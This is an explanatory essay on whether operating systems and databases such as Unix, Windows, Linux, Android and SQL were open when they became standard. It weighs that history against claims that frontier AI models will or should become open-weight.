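# Was foundational software infrastructure open when it became standard, and does the history apply to frontier AI models?

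## What is claimed about past software, and how can the claim be tested?

Software infrastructure is the software that other software relies on: operating systems, databases, the programs and rules that carry internet traffic, and the cloud platforms where companies rent computing power. Much of it today is open source, meaning anyone may read, run, change and share the code. The most capable AI models are mostly closed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their best systems but generally don't release the systems themselves, as Nolan reported in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026).

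People who want AI models to be open often argue that the foundations of computing were open, so AI will end up open too, or ought to. The historical claim can be checked against the record, unlike the forecast about AI, and the answer depends a good deal on the part of the system and the year in question.

### Who makes the claim

Yann LeCun, a former chief AI scientist at Meta who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, made the boldest recent statement of the claim in a keynote at UN headquarters in New York on 23 June 2026. Richardson describes the event in *UN Open Source Week 2026 Part 1* (2026). According to the transcript in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026), LeCun said that in the late 1990s anyone starting an internet service had to buy proprietary machines from Sun Microsystems, Dell, Hewlett Packard and others, and run those companies' proprietary operating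 systems on them. He said people then began to put open-source software on cheap standard hardware, and the older systems were "completely wiped out in the early 2000s". For AI, he said, "The same thing is going to happen." He also cited mobile networks, saying that most phones run an open-source operating system ("unless you have an iPhone") and connect to towers whose software rests on Linux, the best-known open-source operating system. He argued that buyers want open platforms because they are cheaper, more secure and easier to run locally. He called the outcome "inevitable" and said governments should speed it up.

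LeCun also told the audience that in the end "people will just use the best system that's around". That makes the outcome depend on whether open models become good enough, which can't be determined from what happened to Sun's servers. In a statement for the AI Alliance, a nonprofit that he advises, LeCun made a much weaker claim, that some of the most important advances in science and technology came from open science, open-source software and open platforms. Few people would dispute that, but it doesn't imply that any outcome is inevitable.

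A month after the keynote, a group of technology companies published an open letter against restrictions on open models. The first copy, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), is dated 24 July and has 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. It begins with the open-source pioneers of the 1980s, who challenged the belief that software would advance only if companies tightly controlled their code. Software from the open-source community "now supports most of the internet", the signatories write, and the United States faces "a similar choice" over AI. They cite the history twice more, to argue that transparency can protect software better than secrecy and to defend distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) as part of a long tradition of building on existing technology.

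The list of signatories grew quickly. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reported 235 by 2 August, and Microsoft reported more than 270 when it stopped taking names. The longer list, in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), includes Amazon, Google and OpenAI. Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend although both offer mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Anthropic did not sign, and published its own position three days after the letter. The objections Willison reports from that position concern cyberattacks, biological attacks and authoritarian governments, and do not mention the history of software.

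More than 270 organizations signed the same paragraph of history, and many of them had a commercial reason to. Their signatures are good evidence of who wants open models, but very weak evidence about software in the 1980s and 1990s. Axios observed that a company's way of making money helps to predict its view: Nvidia gains from every additional model that creates demand for its chips, while Anthropic and OpenAI depend on selling access to models that nobody else has. The paragraph could still be true despite these interests, but it needs to be checked.

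The letter's first sentence is also very close to an account published three weeks earlier in Fortune, *I argued with the father of open source for 2 years* (2026), by David Siegel, a computer scientist and co-founder of the investment firm Two Sigma. Open Athena, an organization that Siegel founded, is among the letter's later signatories. In the 1980s Siegel had an office at MIT next door to Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, and argued with him on and off for about two years. Siegel started from "the conventional view of the time", that software would advance only under proprietary control, and Stallman eventually talked him out of it. "We have run this experiment before," Siegel writes. "We know how it turns out." He wants governments, companies and charities to pay for open AI as they once paid for open software.

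Reflection AI, a startup that builds open models and signed the letter on the first day, traces its approach to the values behind "the internet, Linux, and the open protocols that built modern computing". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had already compared AI to Linux in a July 2024 essay, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". The big computer companies had each built a closed version of Unix, an operating system for powerful machines, and Linux, an open system that works in much the same way, later overtook them. Zuckerberg expected AI to develop similarly, with Meta's Llama models leading the way. LWN's *Zuckerberg* (2024), a Linux news site's report on the essay, called Llama's own claim to be open source "debatable at best". Meta later released a mix of open and closed models. In August 2026 it released a new family of small open models and said it would also open Muse Spark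 1.2, its most advanced model on the market.

Some people in software dispute the story. Briefly's *How much will openness matter to AI?* calls the idea of openness as a force of nature "comforting" and "mostly wrong".

### Source code, interfaces and weights

Programmers write software as source code, which is text that a person can read and edit. Another program translates it into machine code, the numeric instructions that a processor carries out. Customers who receive only the machine code can run the software but can hardly study or alter it. Even when people can read the source code, copyright gives its owner control over copies, and the owner grants permissions in a licence. Ramaswamy and Perault explain in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (2026), written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, that open-source software must let anyone use, study, modify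 and share it, in perpetuity and with few restrictions. Proprietary software has one owner who controls it, and others need that owner's permission to copy, change or reimplement it.

Most large systems have at least two layers, and people who argue about openness often have different ones in mind. The interface is the commands, formats or rules through which other software uses the system. The implementation is the code that carries those commands out. A protocol is an interface that sets what messages between computers look like and what each side may send in reply. An interface can be open even when its implementation is closed. For example, a company can sell a mail program and keep its code secret, and the program can still exchange messages with others because the rules for sending mail are public. Code Engineered's *When Open Standards and Specs are Better Than Open Source* uses email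 to argue that open specifications often matter more than open code.

Conversely, a company can publish all of its code and still decide alone what goes into the next version, or whether there will be another open version. This control over future changes is called governance.

A de facto standard is what most users in some category have adopted, so that newcomers have to match it. A formal standard is a specification that a recognized standards body has approved. A system can be either one without being the other.

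Two mechanisms make de facto standards hard to dislodge. The first is the network effect, in which a product becomes more useful to each user as more people use it. A word processor whose files a user's colleagues can all open is more useful than a slightly better one whose files they can't. The second is lock-in, in which the difficulty of switching ties a user to one supplier. A bank that has written thousands of programs for one database would have to rewrite and retest them to move to another, so it may keep paying for the old database long after becoming dissatisfied with it. Fear of lock-in underlies much of the case for open AI. In *Open Source Wins*, Cox, an IBM research executive, writes that nobody wants to depend on a proprietary model that has become critical infrastructure.

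A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model, trained on very broad data, that people adapt to many tasks, such as answering questions or writing code. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. Training adjusts an enormous number of values, called weights, until the model produces good output. Running the model means using those weights to do arithmetic on whatever the user types in. When a company keeps the weights private, customers send requests to its computers and receive only the answers. When a company releases the weights, the model is called open-weight, and anyone with enough hardware can run and modify it. The company can't undo the release.

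Siegel complains that today's open releases include the code that runs a model but withhold the training data and the code that built the model, so the user gets "magic numbers you can run but cannot explain". One LWN reader, commenting on Zuckerberg's essay, compared the weights to machine code, the training data to source code, and the training procedure to the instructions for building a program. On that comparison, an open-weight release looks more like a free download of a finished program than like Linux. The comparison isn't exact, since people can usefully modify weights by training them further, while machine code is much harder to modify. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open-source software, also has a definition for AI that requires information about the training data.

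### Three versions of the claim

"Computing was built on open software" can mean at least three things:

- Version A: the infrastructure was open when it became standard.
- Version B: the infrastructure became standard while it was closed, and opened later.
- Version C: some layer of the infrastructure was open all along, whatever happened to the other layers.

The different versions of the claim lead to different expectations about AI. If infrastructure was already open when it became standard, today's closed frontier models break with precedent, and it is reasonable to suspect that something has gone wrong. If infrastructure was usually closed when it became standard, closed frontier models are what we should expect at this stage. The useful questions are then what later opened the software, how long that took, and whether the same forces can act on a model that is very expensive to train.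 If only one layer of the infrastructure was open, AI could follow the same pattern even if the weights are never released, as long as something else, such as the format of requests to a model, is open to all.

The clearest statement of version A is in *Are Open AI Models Safe?* (2023), where Irving Wladawsky-Berger, who led IBM's adoption of Linux, writes that the infrastructures beneath the internet and the web "were all built on open source software". His own recollections are in some tension with this claim. When IBM announced its support for Linux on 10 January 2000, about four years after setting up an Internet Division, Linux was "still not all that well known in the commercial marketplace", and some customers were perplexed that IBM would back something so far from the mainstream. Open-source software was also still fairly new in supercomputing when a presidential advisory committee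 set up a panel to study it in October 1999. Linux is only one piece of the internet, so this evidence doesn't refute version A for every piece, but it does show that a participant can remember the mainstream as closed and still summarize the era as open.

LeCun's story about servers supports version B. He says that in the late 1990s, a person who wanted to run a website "would have to" buy a proprietary machine with a proprietary operating system. That describes something close to a de facto standard, and it was closed. The open-source replacement came a few years later. If AI follows the same path, it will first become standard in closed form, which is roughly where the frontier labs are now. What happens next would then depend on whether an equivalent of Linux plus cheap hardware appears.

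A fair account has to score for openness both the system that first became standard in a category and the one that displaced it. Linux was open when it became standard, which gives LeCun's claim some support, but it was the second standard in its category. People who bought servers in 1998 chose among closed systems, and the later success of an open one did not help them at the time.

His list of casualties is also too long. Dell Technologies was among the first 25 signatories of the July letter, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise signed later. If his account is right, the practice of selling servers with hardware and operating system as one proprietary package disappeared, but some of the sellers adapted.

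Zuckerberg's comparison also puts closed versions of Unix first and Linux afterwards. Cox implies the same order, since Linux and other open software of the 1990s could only have "challenged the dominant proprietary systems" if those systems were already dominant. Siegel's memoir and the July letter both say that in the 1980s most people in the business believed in proprietary control. They describe open software's success in the present tense, saying that it "now" supports or powers most of the internet. Statistics in this debate also tend to describe recent software. Ramaswamy and Perault cite a 2022 study which found some open-source software in up to 98 percent of codebases. That figure does not show what was open when those codebases' foundations became standard, or how much of each codebase is open.

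Supporters of Version C draw opposite conclusions from it. Reflection AI puts "open protocols" beside Linux, which mixes a claim about interfaces with a claim about code. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) keeps the two separate. In its account, open internet standards let the digital economy grow, and the large technology companies then grew rich by building a "closed superstructure" on top of them. LeCun's server story doesn't bear on Version C, because it leaves out the protocols that the proprietary machines used to communicate.

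### Fixing the date and asking three questions

To tell the versions apart one needs a date. The adoption date of a system is the year in which it became the de facto standard in its category. For that year, one can put three separate questions:

1. Was the interface open? It was if its owner or authors had published the specification and anyone could implement it without permission or a fee.
2. Was the implementation open? It was if anyone could read, run, change and redistribute working code.
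3. Was the governance open? It was if several independent parties shared control over future changes.

The adoption date matters even if the software later became open, for two reasons. The first is lock-in. Before a system becomes standard, users who dislike its terms can easily go elsewhere. Afterwards they mostly can't, so whatever is closed at that moment gives its owner a hold over them. The second is the comparison with AI. LeCun told the UN that AI has, to some extent, "already become a platform" that many people rely on. If so, AI's adoption date is about now, and the right comparison is with past software when it became standard, not with Linux after three decades.

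Whether a program was open when it became standard can depend on what "open" means. Suppose that in 1988 a fictional company, Harbor Systems, starts selling Manifest, a program that tracks shipping containers. Harbor keeps the code and the message format secret. In 1991, after complaints from customers, it publishes the format and lets anyone use it for free. By 1994 most ports run Manifest, and a port that can't read its messages loses business. In 2002 Harbor releases the code under an open-source licence. In 2008 it hands control to a foundation that eight shipping companies run together.

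| Year | Event | Interface | Implementation | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Harbor starts selling Manifest | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| 1991 | Harbor publishes the message format | Open | Closed | Closed |
| 1994 | Most ports use Manifest (adoption date) | Open | Closed | Closed |
| 2002 | Harbor releases the code | Open | Open | Closed |
| 2008 | A foundation takes control | Open | Open | Open |

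The world's ports run on open-source software today, but the code became open source eight years after the ports standardized on it, so version B is true of the code. The message format was already open when it became standard. An enthusiast who is thinking of formats and a sceptic who is thinking of code can therefore disagree without either being wrong.

The choice of date can distort the result as much as the choice of layer. Suppose an analyst limits the category to fully automated ports, and most of those adopted Manifest in 2003, when its code was already open. Manifest's history now supports version A, but only because the definition of the category has changed.

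For that reason one has to name the category before looking up the date, as buyers at the time would have named it. "Operating systems for web servers" and "operating systems" are both reasonable categories with different winners. When the evidence gives only a span of years, a verdict is safe if it is the same at both ends and doubtful if it isn't. A formal standard is not enough to establish the adoption date, since a standards body can approve a specification that nobody uses, or one that everybody has been using for a decade.

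Many real systems are partly open. An owner may let customers read the code but forbid them to redistribute it, or publish a specification but charge for the right to implement it. Neither arrangement meets the definitions above, but scoring it "closed" would equate it with secrecy and ignore access that mattered to users. "Partly open" is a fair score if the missing permission is named. Governance needs particular care, because an owner can set up a committee and keep the deciding vote. Siegel calls today's open-weight releases "a courtesy, not a commitment", which is a point about governance, since the released weights stay released but the company alone decides about the next ones.

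The three questions don't cover everything that people value in openness. O'Reilly's *Why open source matters for AI*, for instance, argues that keeping a market open depends more on "how easy it is to swap out one component for another" than on the licence of any one component. An open interface helps make components easy to swap, but doesn't guarantee it.

The choice of cases matters as much as the scoring. The fair procedure is to start with the systems that became standard in each category, including those whose owners never opened anything and those that have since disappeared, and only then to ask what was open. Starting with Linux and Apache, a widely used open-source web server, would bias the result because both are famous for being open.

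## Were operating systems open when they became standard?

An operating system controls a computer's hardware and runs the other programs on it. Different ones became standard on different kinds of machine. IBM's systems ran mainframes, the large central computers of companies and governments. Unix spread through universities and then to engineers' workstations and large servers. Microsoft's MS-DOS, and later Windows, ran personal computers. Linux came after all of these. It spread on servers and is the basis of Android, Google's operating system for phones.

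Scored at roughly the dates when they became standard, they come out like this:

| System | Where and when it became standard | Interface | Implementation | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM mainframe systems | Large organizations, late 1960s | Partly open: documented for customers, not for rivals | Partly open: customers got the source code, for one maker's machines | Closed |
| Unix | Universities, late 1970s; workstations and large servers, mid-1980s | Partly open at first, largely open by the mid-1980s | Partly open: licensees could read and change the code but not give it to outsiders | Closed |
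| MS-DOS and Windows | Personal computers, 1980s and 1990s | Partly open: published for people writing applications | Closed | Closed |
| Linux | Servers, 2003 or later | Open | Open | Partly open: many independent contributors, one final arbiter |
| Android | Phones, about 2011 | Open base, closed Google services | Open base, closed Google services | Closed |

Only Linux had fully open code when it became standard, and it replaced systems that were already established. People who remember the period disagree mostly about the "partly open" scores, especially the one for Unix.

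### IBM's source code

According to *Two Bits*, Kelty's (2008) history of free software, computer companies in the 1950s and 1960s mainly sold machines, with software as part of the purchase. Computers differed so much that a program written for one was useless on another. IBM and its competitors saw no benefit in standardizing source code, since that could only help their rivals. At the end of the 1960s, IBM decided to sell software separately, partly in response to an antitrust suit, but it kept supplying the source. Joshua Knight, an IBM employee writing in a personal capacity, recalled in *IBM policies on distribution of "source"* (1988) that before 1983 the company distributed source for most if not all of its mainframe software.

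Customers used the source code. *OCO*, an account of a survey by SHARE, the association of IBM's large customers, reports that they wanted it because the manuals were poor and because they wanted to modify the programs. MVS, IBM's main operating system at the time, was among the products whose source they wanted most.

It is less clear whether customers could also pass the code on. In the 1960s it was uncertain whether copyright covered programs, so some early IBM code may have been free for anyone to copy. But a copy was of little use without an IBM machine, and IBM alone decided what went into the next version. "Partly open" seems the fairest score for the code. The score for the interface is less certain because there is less evidence about it.

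IBM (1983) then announced, in a letter to customers on 8 February, that it would restrict or withhold the source code of selected new programs and new versions. Where it withheld the source, customers would get machine code, or "object code only". IBM would review each program separately, so some would continue to ship as before. Customers who received restricted source could use it only to connect their own programs, make modifications and find faults. The new terms also prohibited customers from translating any licensed program's machine code back into readable form. IBM's stated reason was "increased protection of IBM's programming investment and technology".

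Knight was at a SHARE meeting that year when IBM explained the policy, and people protested by passing round buttons that read "When Source is Outlawed, Only Outlaws will have Source". But IBM's systems had been standard for well over a decade, and companies that had built their operations on them could not easily leave. Customers had been reading the code because IBM let them, and IBM had no obligation to continue.

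### What a Unix licence allowed

Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie wrote the first version of Unix in 1969 at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. A 1956 antitrust settlement made AT&T wary of selling software, so it licensed Unix without treating it as a product. Otis Wilson of AT&T recalled in *The Business Evolution of the Unix System* (1985) that the company's policy was "As is, no support, payment in advance!"

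One early university licence for Unix survives, issued in December 1974 to the Catholic University in Nijmegen, in the Netherlands. Ritchie discusses it in Bell Labs' *Old licenses and prices* and thinks AT&T probably used the same text for all educational customers. The university paid a $150 administrative fee and no royalties. Clause 2.01 allowed use "for educational and academic purposes only". Clause 4.05 barred the university from disclosing the software, "or methods and concepts utilized therein", to anyone except employees and students who needed it for those purposes. Some university lawyers disliked the part about concepts. Ritchie calls it "a bit peculiar", because he and Thompson had already published the concepts in a leading computing journal.

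Within those limits, access was generous. The tape from Bell Labs usually held the complete source code, and users were free to fix and extend it. John Lions, a lecturer at the University of New South Wales, paid the equivalent of $150 and got his tape in December 1974, according to *On the Early History and Impact of Unix*. He later wrote a textbook that printed the core's source code with a commentary. AT&T allowed only licensees to have the book, but students all over the world read it in photocopies of photocopies. Kelty remarks that by 1980 Unix was "the most widely and deeply understood trade secret in computing history".

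AT&T tightened the licence terms as it realised how valuable Unix was. The licence for Version 7, released around 1979, prohibited teachers from studying the source code in courses. Kelty's source for this is Andrew Tanenbaum, a computer scientist in Amsterdam, who wrote that many universities complied by teaching only theory. Tanenbaum instead wrote Minix, a small system that worked like Unix but contained none of AT&T's code, so that his students could read the code of a real operating system.

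Companies paid far more than universities. When the first commercial requests arrived in 1974, Wilson writes, AT&T had no commercial price. Some people at the company wanted a price high enough to discourage buyers, while others, including the developers, wanted it artificially low to encourage experiments. AT&T decided to set the price according to the market.

In 1979 the source code of Unix Version 6 cost a company $20,000 and a university $230, according to Tim Sesow (1991), in *Source for UNIX*, who bought a university licence that year. In 1981 a company paid $28,000 for Version 7 and had to give AT&T the processor's serial number and the machine's exact location, according to Gromnitsky (2023), in *AT&T prices for Unix v7 in 1981*. Craig Jackson, posting to a Unix discussion group, reported prices of $40,000 for 32V in 1980 and $65,000 for the later System V Release 3, plus roughly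 $16,000 to put the source on a second machine. Price sheets reproduced in *Some AT&T Promotional Material/Pricing from Early 80s* also list a $25,000 charge for the right to sublicense Unix in machine code. By October 1992 a source licence cost $100,000, according to Harding (1992), in *Unix pioneer ends BSD research*.

A small firm that wanted the current source code had to pay five times as much, although the newer versions did more. Universities still paid little. Bell Labs charged them $400 for most versions in 1983 and $800 for the newest in 1984, although a university that wanted to use Unix for its own administration, such as student registration, had to pay about $16,000.

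### Was this open?

Clement Cole, an engineer who used Unix at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1970s, writes in his memoir *UNIX* that the system was "open" but licensed, and that it amounted to open source as people understand the term today. He says anyone at a university could get a licence, and licensed sites traded code freely. A site proved it was licensed by mailing a photocopy of the signature page of its AT&T licence. Once Carnegie Mellon had another university's page on file, the two could exchange tapes without hindrance. Cole never found commercial fees more than a small hurdle, because the hardware cost so much more.

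Cole addresses the objection that this was a closed club. He concedes that by the mid-1980s and early 1990s many students found it hard to see the source code, particularly where a university ran a manufacturer's version of Unix. But he replies that the ideas behind Unix, which in his view defined it, were in print by then, and that in his own experience Unix had always been freely available.

Others who were there describe it differently. Doug McIlroy, who worked on Unix at Bell Labs, writes in *System Economics* (2017) that nobody in the lab used the word "open", and that the lawyers made sure everyone knew Unix was a trade secret. MIT's lawyers banned Unix there for a time because they thought a university could not adequately protect such a secret. Sesow says universities never distributed Unix freely, since each had to sign a contract forbidding disclosure to outsiders. In January 1985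 someone complained online that AT&T gave universities cheap source code and told everyone else "Let them eat binaries" (machine code). Phil Ngai's reply, *AT&T and Unix* (1985), proposed that 84 people form a company to split the initial fees of $84,000, after which each further source licence for a small system would cost $1,000.

This disagreement is mostly about whose access counts. Cole was at a well-connected university during the most relaxed years, and his account is credible. But his photocopied signature pages are also good evidence for the other side, since a site without one could not get the code. Unix licensees could not give AT&T's code to non-licensees, so the implementation was only partly open. Kelty similarly corrects another historian for calling Unix "non-proprietary", pointing out that AT&T owned it outright and licensed it cheaply. The ban on sharing code with non-licensees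 mattered little to a professor in 1976 but a lot to a start-up in 1985.

Cole's argument about ideas is stronger when applied to the interface. Several people who had read the published descriptions wrote their own compatible systems. AT&T investigated one of these systems, Coherent, and decided not to sue its makers. By the early 1990s, so many programs ran on Unix-like systems that industry standards, including the formal standard POSIX, specified the interface. The interface was open in practice by the time Unix became the usual choice for workstations, even though the old university licence was meant to keep the "methods and concepts" secret.

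AT&T kept control over the future of Unix. Cole (2018) recalls in *Thoughts on UNIX Licensing vs UNIX Technology* that the company wrote a new commercial licence for every release, and manufacturers such as DEC, Hewlett-Packard and IBM felt that it was changing the rules after they had invested in Unix.

Unix and the IBM mainframes don't quite fit any of the three versions of the claim about open foundations. In both cases, the owner gave users a good deal of access early on, when it made its money from something else, and less once it saw the software as valuable in itself.

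### The lawsuit over Berkeley's Unix

The University of California, Berkeley, had been adding to Unix since the 1970s, partly with government money, and distributed the results as the Berkeley Software Distribution, or BSD. In the mid-1980s most manufacturers of Unix machines shipped Berkeley's version rather than AT&T's because it had networking and a faster file system. Marshall Kirk McKusick, one of BSD's developers, describes this in a history published by O'Reilly. Everyone who received BSD still needed an AT&T source licence because it contained AT&T code.

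As the licence became more expensive, makers of networking products asked Berkeley for the parts it had written itself. Berkeley released its networking code in June 1989 on terms that let anyone copy, change and sell it. The developer Keith Bostic then proposed releasing the rest of the system the same way. He recruited volunteers over the internet to rewrite the Unix utilities using only published descriptions of what each one did, and within 18 months they had replaced nearly all the important ones. Bostic, McKusick and Mike Karels went through the core of the system file by file and removed whatever came from AT&T. They could not easily rewrite six of the files, so they left these out and released everything else in June 1991 as Networking Release 2, or Net2. Within six months another programmer, Bill Jolitz, had written replacements for the six files and put a complete working system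 online for free.

A new company, Berkeley Software Design (BSDi), sold a version with source code for $995 and advertised it as 99 percent cheaper than AT&T's. AT&T's subsidiary Unix System Laboratories (USL) sued BSDi in April 1992 and later added the university, claiming that both were distributing its copyrighted code and trade secrets. USL asked the court to stop distribution until the trial.

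In March 1993 the judge refused USL's request in *UNIX System Laboratories, Inc. v. Berkeley Software Design, Inc* (Debevoise, 1993). His opinion rested on two points. On copyright, American law at the time meant that an owner could lose protection by publishing a work without a copyright notice. AT&T had sent the source code of 32V, the version from which Berkeley had started, to thousands of licensees with no notice on it. USL argued that this was not publication, because it had screened its corporate customers. Debevoise answered that USL had screened them only as any landlord screens tenants, to find ones who would pay and take care of the property. AT&T had omitted the notice deliberately. Tech Monitor reported that it had removed the notice on legal advice, because a notice might imply that the code was in general circulation and so weaken the claim that it was secret.

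Debevoise found that the names of files and functions were not trade secrets, since anyone could print them from the machine code that AT&T distributed without restriction. Leaving aside comments and shared definitions, the two systems had 56 lines in common in the core and 130 in the remaining 1.3 million lines. The judge could not tell whether anything in those common lines, or in the overall organization of the system, was still secret, so USL had not shown that it would probably win.

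Debevoise made a preliminary ruling about missing notices and insufficient evidence, and the case never came to trial. The opinion doesn't support Cole's memoir, which describes it as a court declaring the ideas of Unix open because of the 1956 settlement. Debevoise also saw "an enormous difference" between an expert reconstructing a system from textbooks and the same expert downloading it whole, which goes against the view that published ideas were as good as published code.

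Novell bought USL soon afterwards and preferred to settle. Berkeley removed three of the 18,000 files in Net2, changed some others and added USL copyright notices to about 70. The joint announcement, forwarded to a mailing list in February 1994 (Demetriou, 1994, *UCB/USL lawsuit settled*), confirmed that the resulting system, 4.4BSD-Lite, would need no USL licence or royalties. The system came out that June. A largely complete descendant of Unix was now indisputably open, about twenty years after the first university licences and roughly a decade after Unix had become standard on workstations.

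During the two years of litigation, anyone thinking of building on Berkeley's code had to consider that a court might bar its use. Richard Stallman told Harding that the suit had made "everybody in the Unix community scared to use NET/2", because USL would not say which parts infringed. Linux attracted its first large group of developers in those same years. The uncertainty may well have helped Linux, which contained no AT&T code, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

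### MS-DOS and Windows

Microsoft's standard operating systems for personal computers, MS-DOS and then Windows, were closed except for the application interface, which was partly open. Microsoft sold both systems as machine code and kept the source to itself. It published the interface that applications use, for example to open a file or draw a window, because people buy an operating system for the applications that run on it. Microsoft wrote this documentation for application programmers, and a rival building a compatible replacement had to find out by experiment whatever it left out. Microsoft could also change the interface whenever it liked.

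Buyers adopted Windows even though its source code was closed. Windows accounted for 92 percent of the desktop operating systems shipped in 2000, according to figures from the research firm IDC (Scott Bekker, 2001, *IDC*). Its share had grown since the start of the government's antitrust trial against Microsoft. The exact year in which Windows became standard does not affect the score, because its source code was closed in every plausible year.

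Windows is the clearest counterexample to the claim that the foundations of computing were open when they became standard. It also counts against the weaker claim that closed foundations open up later, because it never did.

### Linux on servers

Linus Torvalds began Linux in 1991 as a student in Finland. He had been using Minix, Tanenbaum's teaching system, and wanted a system that took full advantage of the new personal computers. Tanenbaum kept Minix small enough to print in a textbook, and his publisher held the copyright. Torvalds wrote his code from scratch, and anyone could read, change and share it years before most businesses had heard of Linux.

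The Unix design was more than twenty years old by then. Linux worked like Unix, so programmers who had learned Unix at university already knew how to use it, and many existing programs needed little change. Much of what people call Linux also came from elsewhere. McKusick estimated that about half of the utilities packaged with it came from BSD, and its developers relied on tools from Stallman's Free Software Foundation. Bostic's volunteers and Torvalds could replace AT&T's code because the Unix interface was open, so they knew exactly what the replacement had to do.

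Linux reached the server market in the late 1990s. Redmond Channel Partner's *IDC Expects Strong Shipment Growth Flat Revenues in Server OS Market* (2000) reports that Linux passed Novell's NetWare in 1999 to become the second most shipped server system, with 1.3 million new licences. IDC predicted 4.7 million new licences for 2004 and revenue of little more than $85 million, or about $18 a copy. Computerworld New Zealand reported that Linux had 27 percent of server shipments in 2000 and Windows had 41 percent. An IDC analyst told the publication that critics could no longer dismiss Linux as a fad.

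Operating systems rank differently by server spending. Customers spent about $60 billion on servers in 2000, including $29 billion on Unix machines, 14 percent more than the year before, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *IDC Server Sales Grew in Q4* (2001). They spent $13.9 billion on Windows machines and less than that on Linux machines.

By October 2003 Windows had more than half of new server licences, Linux had 23.1 percent and Unix had fallen to 11 percent, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *IDC Windows Dominates Server Market* (2003). The drop in Linux's share since 2000 may not be real, because IDC revises its numbers and the later figure counts only paid copies. Anyone could install Linux without paying, so all these figures probably understate Linux's share.

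IDC's figures support only part of LeCun's claim that open software wiped out the proprietary server systems. Unix lost ground to systems that ran on cheap hardware, including Linux, but the most widely shipped server system in 2003 was Windows, which is also proprietary. The claim is therefore wrong for servers in general at that date. It may still be right for the machines that run internet services, which LeCun was talking about, because IDC also counted the office servers that store files and manage printers.

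This also means that Linux became the standard server system later than LeCun's account implies, some time after 2003. The exact year doesn't affect the score, because the code was open throughout. Governance is harder to score. Thousands of people contribute, many of them employed by competing companies (IBM was an early and large investor), but Torvalds makes the final decision on what goes into the official version. Anyone who disagrees can take the code and start a rival version, which no Unix licensee could do with AT&T's code.

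### Android

LeCun's other example was the phone. Android is built on Linux, and Google publishes the base system under open-source licences, so a manufacturer can put it on a device without asking anyone. The Play Store, Google Maps and a background component called Google Play Services are separate and closed, and a manufacturer needs Google's permission to include them. Many apps rely on Play Services for notifications, location or payments, and work badly or not at all without it.

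Amazon built its Fire tablets on the open base without Google's services, and Chinese phone makers did the same for their home market, where those services are mostly unavailable. But these companies had to supply their own app stores and replacements for Google's services, which few manufacturers can afford. Google also decides what goes into each new version and does much of the work in private before publishing the code. When Android became the leading phone system, around 2011, a manufacturer could copy its code for free but still needed Google's agreement to sell what most buyers outside China would have recognized as an Android phone.

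## Were databases open when they became standard?

A database system stores an organization's records and lets many programs read and change them at once. Most business databases today are relational, meaning they keep data in tables of rows and columns. A shop might have one table of customers and another of orders, with the customer's number in both so the system can match orders to customers. SQL is the language people and programs use to request data from a relational database. The query `SELECT name FROM customers WHERE city = 'Leeds'` returns the names of all customers in Leeds, and the system works out how to find them. With older kinds of database, programmers had to specify the route from record to record themselves.

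SQL became the standard language for relational databases in the mid-1980s. By then anyone could build a product that supported it, but the products that companies bought from IBM, Oracle and their competitors were closed. Version C of the historical claim, in which one layer was open all along, therefore fits databases better than it fits operating systems.

### IBM published the language and Oracle sold it first

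Edgar Codd, a researcher at IBM, proposed the relational model in 1970. IBM's San Jose laboratory then built a prototype, System R, to test whether the idea was practical. The first of several papers on the prototype's language appeared in 1974, according to O'Reilly's *Brief History of SQL in Relational Database Systems*. In it, Donald Chamberlin and Raymond Boyce presented the language, then called SEQUEL, and printed its grammar, the exact rules for what counts as a valid command. Other companies could use the grammar to write their own versions, and IBM later thought publishing it had been a mistake, according to *The History of SQL Standards* (Kozubek-Krycuń, 2020). IBM's researchers also published a good deal about how the system worked, including a 1981 technical history by 16 members of the System R team, which is listed in the references of *The 1995 SQL Reunion* (McJones, 1997),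 a collection of the team's recollections.

Larry Ellison read the System R papers. According to Hello World's *The last thing they did together*, he guessed that IBM would eventually sell such a database for its mainframes, and he built one for cheaper minicomputers. His company, Relational Software, began selling it as Oracle in 1979, about two years before IBM had a comparable product, and later took the same name. Ellison's programmers had IBM's published ideas but not its code, so they wrote their own and kept it closed. IBM's openness about the language thus led to very early competition, but only between closed products.

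The main rival to SQL was QUEL, the language of Ingres, a relational database that Michael Stonebraker and Eugene Wong built at the University of California, Berkeley. Database course notes from the University of Helsinki describe QUEL as the best-known alternative to SQL. QUEL lost even though Berkeley distributed the Ingres source code cheaply, which made its implementation more open than IBM's or Oracle's. IBM was the largest computer company and had chosen SQL, so vendors that used SQL could promise customers some compatibility with IBM. The company that sold Ingres commercially eventually had to add SQL.

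### The committee's draft and the market

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) approves formal standards in the United States, and a technical committee called X3H2 wrote the one for SQL. Michael Gorman, the committee's secretary from its first meeting in 1978, described the work in *Is SQL a Real Standard Anymore?* (2001). The committee began with a language for network databases, an older type in which programs follow links between records. In 1982 it took on relational databases too. After several meetings, Phil Shaw of IBM suggested starting from the specification of SQL/DS, IBM's first SQL product, and rewrote that document as a draft.

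The committee accepted Shaw's draft and spent two years enlarging it. But by 1984, vendors everywhere were building products that closely resembled DB2, IBM's newer mainframe database. The committee therefore cut a great deal from its draft so that as many companies as possible could easily implement the rest. It finished by the end of that year, and after an approval procedure of nearly two years, ANSI approved the standard on 16 October 1986.

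According to Gorman, SQL was already the de facto standard among relational products when the committee settled the text. The SQL standard, which succeeded, described what companies were already selling. ANSI also approved the same committee's network language in 1986, but that standard had very little effect because the market was moving to relational databases.

ANSI's *Database Language SQL* (1986) was copyrighted and readers had to buy it, but anyone could build a product that followed it without permission or a fee. That makes the language open by the definitions used here. Control over the standard was also shared, since the parent committee that approved it included computer makers such as IBM, Digital Equipment and Hewlett-Packard, and large users such as American Express, Visa and the Department of Defense. IBM still had a considerable advantage, because the committee that drafted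 it had started from one IBM product and trimmed the draft to resemble another.

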